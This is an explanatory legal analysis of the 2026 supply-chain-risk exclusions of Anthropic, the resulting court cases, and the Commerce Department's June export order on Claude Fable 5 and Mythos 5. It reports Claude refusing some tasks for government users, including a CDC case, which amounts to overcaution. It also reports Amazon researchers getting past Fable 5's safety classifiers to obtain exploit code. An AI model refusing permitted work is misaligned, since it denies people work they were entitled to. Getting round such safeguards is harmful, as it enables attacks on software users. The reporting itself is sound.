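On March 3, 2026, Hegseth signed two orders excluding Anthropic from Pentagon purchases, one under section 3252 and the other under FASCSA, which Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, described as "rarely used". Both statutes let officials keep a product out of government systems because somebody might tamper with it. They define a supply-chain risk in similar terms, but the differences between their definitions largely decided the two lawsuits.

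| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology that an agency buys, directly or through contractors |
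| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Supplier's chance to answer beforehand | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days, unless the agency head finds an urgent national-security interest |

Congress passed section 3252 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. In 2012 the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to Judge Lin's final ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security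 and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why he rejected them. Pentagon regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Lin presumed that Congress did not require a hearing for the supplier because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights.

FASCSA requires similar findings. Hegseth also invoked the law's urgency exception, which let him exclude Anthropic immediately and hear its objections later. Anthropic therefore learned of the exclusion from a letter it received on March 4, after the order had taken effect.

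### How far each ban reached

The narrowest ban covered the Pentagon's own systems. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network. Section 3252 could justify that order only for national security systems, but FASCSA applies more broadly to information technology.

The same memorandum extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon and required officials to write it into current and future contracts. The government usually imposes such bans through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the clause prohibits a contractor from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". Contractors have to look for Anthropic's models in their own tools and in software they buy. They also have to answer requests,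 which vary in form, to certify that they do not use the models.

Hegseth's February 27 announcement went much further, prohibiting the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin observed in March that this would have barred a company from being a defense contractor if it used Claude for its customer-service chatbot, according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*.

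The government's lawyers admitted that no statute supported the ban on commercial dealings, and they asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew the announcement, and when Lin asked the lawyers to agree to an injunction against it, they declined and told her the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Lin treated the announcement as a binding order. She reasoned that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already suggested that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

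The wider ban therefore never had valid legal force, but companies had good reason to obey it for four weeks, until Lin suspended it on March 26. It is also the clearest case of punishment in the dispute, because getting an unrestricted model for itself did not require the Pentagon to stop a supplier from using Claude in its shops or call centers.

Suppose a cloud company runs classified servers and a travel-booking website for the Pentagon, and rents computing power to ordinary businesses. It offers Claude to all its customers, and its engineers use Claude to write code.

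Either statute would let the Pentagon demand that the company take Claude off the classified servers. Section 3252 would not apply to the booking website, which is not a national security system. FASCSA probably would, and the engineers would have to stop using Claude to write the site's code because that work is part of performing a Pentagon contract. If the company also has a Claude chatbot that answers employees' questions about leave, including questions from those engineers, it is unclear whether that counts as part of performing the contract. The National Law Review's analysis warned that some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely when faced with such questions.

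A cloud company with Pentagon contracts could still sell Claude to a hospital and rent Anthropic the servers it uses to train its next model. Hegseth's announcement would have prohibited both, so cloud companies would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which cannot operate without cloud servers.

### The first court decisions

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges to a FASCSA order go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under section 3252 start in a district court. Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26 suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

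Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA order, but Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. They accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm" but considered its interests mainly financial, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. The risk might have looked less contained if Hegseth's wider ban had still been in force, but Lin had suspended it two weeks earlier.

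On April 8, the panel expedited the case without deciding whether the order was legal. But it described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the order, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced. It held the same view in September.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider, through the after-the-fact hearing that FASCSA's urgency exception requires. On June 4, three months after the exclusion took effect and two weeks after oral argument, Anthropic told the court it had received the decision, in which Hegseth kept the designation. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that on June 24 the judges combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first and asked for another round of briefs, which only Henderson thought unnecessary.

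### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against it on September 25. The courts reached opposite results, but their readings of the statutes are compatible.

The Pentagon's case under section 3252 depended on a four-page memorandum Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote on March 2. He argued that Anthropic's usage restrictions would give the company "an operational veto" over the military and that this met the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin replied that Congress had aimed the statute at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its position openly and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

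The government's lawyers then argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Michael had at first warned that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not view the Pentagon's prompts or change a deployed model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers would have to test any new version before it completely replaced the old one. The government did not contest this evidence. Michael swore on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to interfere with Claude before or during an operation, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates.

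Many software suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, and Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked the Pentagon questions and argued with it in public. Her reading fits section 3252 closely, because the word "adversary" would hardly limit the secretary if a supplier could become one by insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon can reasonably say that judges are poorly placed to predict who will turn hostile, but it gave Lin almost no evidence for such a prediction.

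Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, accepted much of this. He wrote that the wording of section 3252 more clearly implies hostile intent and that Lin had reasonably found none on Anthropic's part, but he held that FASCSA does not require any. Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design and operation by training it to decline certain tasks. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, but the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and might supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

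The statute's text supports Katsas on who can pose a risk. Congress wrote "an adversary" in section 3252 but chose "any person" in this statute eight years later. The newer statute's verbs are also somewhat broader. A company might "extract data" for ordinary commercial reasons, and a well-intentioned restriction can still "deny" or "disrupt" a function.

According to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The majority relied on the word's plain meaning, which it said does not always imply bad intent. Under that definition, every developer manipulates its own product simply by designing it, and Congress had no reason to mention sabotage or to specify that an unwanted function must be introduced "maliciously". Henderson argued in her dissent that "or otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it and so covers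 only subversive or deceptive acts. Her reading requires "extract data" to mean something like theft, which is natural in a law about supply-chain security. Her interpretation seems better because it makes no word in the list redundant.

The two courts also interpreted the same history differently. According to Lin, the exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on Pentagon systems. The D.C. Circuit cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users. The record in Lin's case contained one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

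The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He and Lin could both be right, because Anthropic could not have changed the version of Claude that the Pentagon was already using but could have trained the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon decides whether to install a new version, so this is a danger only if the Pentagon's tests would miss the change. The government gave Lin no evidence that they would.

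### Alternatives and notice

Both statutes allow an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure would work. Lin found that Hegseth had merely asserted this. The record did not show which alternatives he had considered, and his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the required discussion of them. Michael, rather than the under secretary for intelligence, had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government argued that these departures were harmless, but Lin thought that proper consideration might have changed the decision, since the Pentagon could have used ordinary contracting procedures to stop buying Claude.

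If the Pentagon had only ended its own purchases, Claude would have remained in products that other contractors supply to it. This is the best argument for an exclusion order. The government made it to Lin, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. Katsas accepted a related argument, that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to the delay and expense of examining Claude's uses system by system.

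He also doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination on the same stated grounds would have, citing reports that investors valued the company at over $900 billion. Lin had given little weight to Anthropic's growth because it came while her injunction was protecting the company. The FASCSA order remained in force throughout, so the valuation is fair evidence that investors could tolerate that order, but not of how they would have reacted if a ban on all commerce with defense contractors had been in effect.

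Lin held that due process required the Pentagon to tell Anthropic its reasons and hear the company's response before acting. Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models, but it did not see his memorandum until after it had sued. Lin also saw no sign of urgency. Hegseth had given the military six months to stop using Claude, and on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract they were still negotiating that "we are very close here".

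The D.C. Circuit majority held that the government had a legitimate need to act quickly and that a prompt explanation and a later chance to object were enough. The need for speed is more plausible than the six-month phase-out suggests, because the United States had gone to war with Iran on February 28. A commander might want to stop new systems from relying on Claude while existing ones kept running.

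The majority's other argument is weaker. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority excused procedural shortcomings because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. But on August 18, in the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, the same court had said that it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond would have made no difference. FASCSA's express exception for urgency may distinguish the cases, but an official's having made up his mind does not normally excuse him from hearing the other side.

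### Refusal or criticism

The two rulings contradict each other on why the Pentagon acted. Anthropic's free-speech claim is much stronger if the Pentagon was responding to the company's public criticism rather than to its refusal of the contract term.

Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the Pentagon had kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. The February ultimatum fits his account because it implied that Hegseth would hold off if Anthropic accepted the term.

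Lin's best evidence is Michael's memorandum. Michael wrote that the dispute began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and grew into an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the Pentagon's records from before the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei published his statement. Trump made his announcement at 3:47 p.m., over an hour before the deadline.

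Lin thought the continuing negotiations also supported Anthropic. She inferred that officials were willing to make a deal quietly once they had punished the company in public. She was less convincing when she said the government had conceded that Anthropic could not have escaped by accepting the term. The government had told her it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. Its lawyers made this argument months later, and it is hard to reconcile with the choice Hegseth had offered.

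The refusal probably triggered the process, and the criticism probably made the response harsher. That would be enough for Anthropic, because Michael's memorandum makes it hard for the government to show that it would have done the same without the speech. The courts may also have disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin considered the president's and Hegseth's announcements together with the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA order.

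At the hearing before Lin, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when asked whether officials would violate the First Amendment by ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president.

Even if Katsas was right about the motive, his ruling does not clear the Pentagon of punishing a refusal, since he found that it acted because of the refusal and held that the law allowed this. Whether the FASCSA order was a punishment depends on whether it went beyond what the Pentagon needed. Removing Claude from weapons and intelligence systems was arguably necessary, but barring a contractor's engineers from using it to write code for a booking website seems excessive. Michael was also close to a deal with Anthropic on March 4, which suggests he did not think the company was too dangerous to deal with. The order looks partly like the removal of an unsuitable product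 and partly like a penalty. The section 3252 designation was much more plainly a penalty, because Hegseth labeled Anthropic a potential saboteur without evidence.

### Lin's remedy and what remains in force

The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in effect. The D.C. Circuit had done this for Hesai's listing, where it found only procedural errors. Lin instead canceled the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's announcement, because Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition and Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban. She added a permanent injunction because canceling them would not stop agencies from following the president's directive again or prevent new retaliation.

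The judge refused to delay the injunction even for seven days, noting that the government had been obeying her preliminary order for five months and had not identified any harm. She blocked the president's directive that agencies stop using Anthropic's products because it was retaliatory and lacked due process, but she rejected Anthropic's argument that he had exceeded his constitutional authority by issuing it.

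The FASCSA order remains in force, so the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's models from its systems, and contractors may not use them to perform Pentagon contracts that carry the ban. A later article in the National Law Review advised contractors to treat the order as an active requirement and to examine direct and indirect uses of the models. The section 3252 designation, the president's directive and the ban on commercial dealings have no effect, so civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defense contractors may use it in their other business.

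### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all its active judges. It argued that the majority had "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed FASCSA's protections for suppliers, that the ruling contradicted the court's own due process decisions, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

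Anthropic has had far more outside support in this case than the government has. Before the panel ruled, Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google who signed in their personal capacities. Through August, the docket listed no brief from another frontier AI company in its own name, though trade groups indirectly represented these companies' interests. In the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), TechNet and three other industry associations complained of heavy compliance burdens and argued that the harm to industry had no justified connection to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The only brief listed in support of the government is from Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute.

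On October 20, former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national-security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's global lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government responded on November 18 that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This claim is hard to accept because few courts have had reason to interpret FASCSA, and the majority's definition of "manipulate" could apply to almost any software.

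The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few petitions for rehearing.

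### What the ruling permits against other companies

If the ruling stands, an agency head can treat ordinary features of commercial software as supply-chain risks. According to the National Law Review's analysis, a company that sells software by subscription could "deny" the government its use, because it can cut off customers who do not pay, and a developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" the application. Every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, which is what the majority held Anthropic had done. OpenAI has also reserved the right to use software that detects misuse and to suspend a government partnership, which would give the Pentagon a further argument against it in a dispute.

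The agency head must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, though the majority accepted a fairly general explanation for the second finding. The order can cover only that agency's own purchases and its contractors' work for it, so FASCSA does not support another ban on all commercial dealings. Excluding a company because of its speech is still unconstitutional, but a company that refused a contract term at the same time will struggle to prove that its speech was the reason.

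Challenges to these orders go to the D.C. Circuit, so a company cannot seek a more favorable reading in California. Unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule, a supplier negotiating with the Pentagon has to consider the risk Henderson described. If it refuses a term, it may lose the contract and the business of every contractor that needs its product for Pentagon work. It could try to reduce this risk by removing the trained refusals and keeping its limits only in the contract. But the majority thought Anthropic dangerous partly because it could turn contractual limits into trained ones, and any company that trains its own models can do the same.

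## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, and Anthropic's two newest models became unavailable to customers worldwide. Most of those customers had never been Pentagon suppliers.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company said officials had approved it, according to Reuters'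 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to S&P Global (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the safeguards with the White House.

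At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

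Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after that. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. One signatory, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, said businesses use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so the shutdown hurt defenders as well as attackers (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to catch the technique Amazon had found. The company says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases.

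Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers worldwide on July 1.

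Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the new classifier stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, and that some users complained that basic biology questions no longer got through. Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other Glasswing partners, in America and abroad, could have Mythos 5, although no license requirement remained.

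### How a letter to one company became a worldwide ban

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters can look up which ones need a license for which country. But it can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without prior public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

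The government never published its letter to Anthropic, but reporters obtained copies and Bloomberg published the text on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds that Lutnick cited, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that provision before.

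Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order treated British and Russian engineers alike, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. On the emerging-technology provision, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they read the Act as requiring first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one, S&P Global reported.

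Lutnick relied on the "deemed exports" rule to reach people inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the rule treats this as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person here means someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco.

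The rule applies most naturally to Anthropic employees who handle the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the weights the cleanest fit for export control. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude. A programmer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer.

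Mayer Brown noted that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code, and that those opinions were still on the BIS website. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

One of the government's two possible replies concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If access can gradually reveal what the weights contain, officials might treat access as a release of the technology. Harvard Law Review found a close comparison in the regulations that counts against this argument. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object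 code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, although an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

The other reply is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought the definition arguably covered answers containing information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. This theory is more persuasive, because the customer receives the answer. But it would justify restricting only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models regardless of what people asked them. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

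On a narrow reading, the letter may not have covered ordinary customers. Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 on that theory, but it would have risked criminal charges by relying on its lawyers' view of an untested legal question.

No court ruled on the order. Because court review of export controls is limited, a challenger could not have won just by showing that Lutnick had explained the order badly or ignored rival models with the same abilities. The challenger could still have argued that access to a model is not an export, or that Lutnick was retaliating for protected speech, but most of the evidence of retaliation would have been in the government's files.

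Legion, an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada, took the first route. It sued in Washington on June 23, calling the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act allows and that AI models are "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from trade restrictions. Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

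### Was the order a punishment?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest defense of the order. In his account, as Rozenshtein summarized it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and officials had asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that officials turned to export control reluctantly, as a last resort. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy.

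The complaint came from Amazon, which supports this account. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it had little reason to help the administration retaliate against the company. Analysts told Roytburg that Amazon also sells competing models, but that would suggest a commercial motive at Amazon rather than a political one in Washington.

Even officials who were not hostile to Anthropic had reason to take the report seriously, because the company had said that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

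The way the dispute ended is better evidence. Lutnick withdrew the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards, while the company was still suing the Pentagon and still rejecting "all lawful uses". Neither side has described any commitment on surveillance or weapons. If officials had imposed the order because of the February refusal, they would probably have asked for a concession on those subjects before giving up their leverage.

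On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, although it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February. Officials were therefore worried about powerful new models even from a company with which they had no quarrel. But they only asked OpenAI to delay a wide release, whereas they forced Anthropic to withdraw a product that people were already using. Some of that difference may be because GPT-5.6 had not yet launched.

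Semafor also reported that officials were concerned about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the risk Lutnick cited but would not explain blocking Fable 5 as well.

The first reason to think the order was punishment is that Amazon's discovery seems to have exposed little. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. One of them, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese company, so a ban on foreigners using Fable 5 would hardly have kept that ability out of China. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. It classed Amazon's finding as this kind of bypass.

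Anthropic was defending its own product, and it compared only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that the same approach would unlock more. But according to Anthropic, Commerce's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the safeguards Fable 5 launched with and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem is also hard to assess. Reuters reported that the administration contacted the company on Friday, June 12, and Lutnick's letter arrived late that afternoon. Anthropic wrote that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The eventual fix took about two weeks to develop and test, so a request on Friday to repair or withdraw the model would in practice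 have been a request to withdraw it that evening. Some reports said Amazon approached Anthropic before the White House, which would have given the company more warning. Even if Anthropic did refuse, it was disputing a technical judgment about a bypass, unrelated to its February objections to military uses.

The missing explanation is also suspicious. In his letter, Lutnick named a legal category of risk but gave no facts showing that the models fell within it. Even with strong evidence, the department might have kept the details secret to avoid helping hackers, but it could have shown Anthropic the evidence privately.

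Officials' remarks are better evidence that they were hostile to Anthropic than that this hostility caused the order. Hegseth wrote on June 14 that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, but he does not run the Commerce Department and could have welcomed the order without having any part in it. Sacks and Emil Michael had publicly attacked the company before the order. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration and later criticized its treatment of Anthropic, said he could not tell whether this was a legal campaign against one company or "extreme national-security hawkery". He found it absurd that an administration willing to export advanced chips to China would stop the British from using an American model.

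The order was probably not a punishment for the February refusal. Officials had a security concern that originated outside the government, they restrained OpenAI in the same month, and they lifted the order without winning any concessions on military use. Hostility toward Anthropic may well have made the order broader and more sudden than it would have been for another company. A narrower order could have exempted Anthropic's staff, who had to repair the safeguards.

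This conclusion warrants only moderate confidence. In the Pentagon case Judge Lin had Michael's memorandum and sworn declarations from both sides, but here nobody outside the government has seen the evaluation that Kessler said Commerce relied on. If it turned out that Commerce's testers had found nothing alarming before June 12, or that officials had knowingly allowed the same weakness in a rival's model, punishment would become the more likely explanation.

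### Why this power is harder to resist than a contract ban

After Lin suspended Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, hospitals and banks with no Pentagon contracts could buy Claude as before. After the export order, every customer lost access to Fable 5, including companies whose staff were all American. Many businesses had built Anthropic's models into sales software, programming tools and automated agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to check every connection through which a foreign employee might reach a restricted model, even indirectly.

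Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). That data might let it keep serving Americans under another such order, but it would still lose its foreign customers, and many of its own researchers could no longer use the model.

The speed of the order made a lawsuit much less useful. Anthropic had waited 17 days for its preliminary injunction against the Pentagon, which is quick for a federal court, and the export order lasted 18 days. A judge might have issued an emergency order sooner, but only by overruling the Commerce Secretary on national security within days, under a statute that leaves little room for review. Meanwhile, Anthropic was losing sales of its best products and had just filed confidentially to go public.

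Anthropic did not sue this time. Its spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly. HSF Kramer advised other businesses to consider cooperating too, because it might bring a faster and better result than litigation. That is sensible advice for a company that needs its product back, but if companies follow it, officials may never have to defend an order that exceeds their powers.

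The settlement gave the government continuing leverage over Anthropic. In his June 30 letter, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He did not define either condition, and Spencer Fane observed that the letter did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

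Anthropic separately promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and computing capacity for government research. It had already been cooperating voluntarily in some of these ways for nearly two years. After June, Anthropic knew that if it withdrew from the arrangement, Commerce might take its newest model off the market the same day. It would have to consider that risk before refusing another demand about military use.

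### Other developers since June

By mid-July Commerce was not publicly known to have sent a similar letter to another AI developer, but it had threatened to use the power again. On June 2, ten days before the export order, Trump had issued an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which companies can show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

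OpenAI had already agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, calling this a short-term step toward wider availability. No public evidence shows that anyone mentioned an export order to OpenAI, and it may have shared the government's concern. But it agreed while Fable 5 was still offline, so it would have known without being told that refusing could lead to a similar order.

A published rule would make it easier to tell whether officials were singling out one company. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical abilities it considers dangerous and list models with those abilities in a temporary control category that all developers could inspect. Kessler told the committee he expected more rules on model releases, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

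Outsiders could easily miss a second order if Commerce issued it the same way. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned of Anthropic's because a widely used product disappeared on a Friday evening. If Commerce sent one before a launch, no customer would lose access to a product, and the public might hear only that the developer had postponed the release.

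## Export licenses for chips and overseas data centers: Nvidia's China sales and the Abu Dhabi campus

The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to restrict Anthropic's models in June, because the software never left the company's servers. Advanced chips don't pose this problem because they are physically shipped. But a frontier AI company seldom applies for the chip license itself, so pressure on it would usually come through a supplier.

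### Who needs a license, and what a delay costs

The company that sends the chips abroad normally applies for the export license. This may be Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, a manufacturer that builds them into servers, or a cloud company equipping its own overseas site. American exporters have needed licenses to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia since October 2023, according to ThePrint. In 2024 Commerce began letting approved foreign data centers receive chips under a general authorization, so their suppliers did not need a license for each shipment. It ended that program in November 2026.

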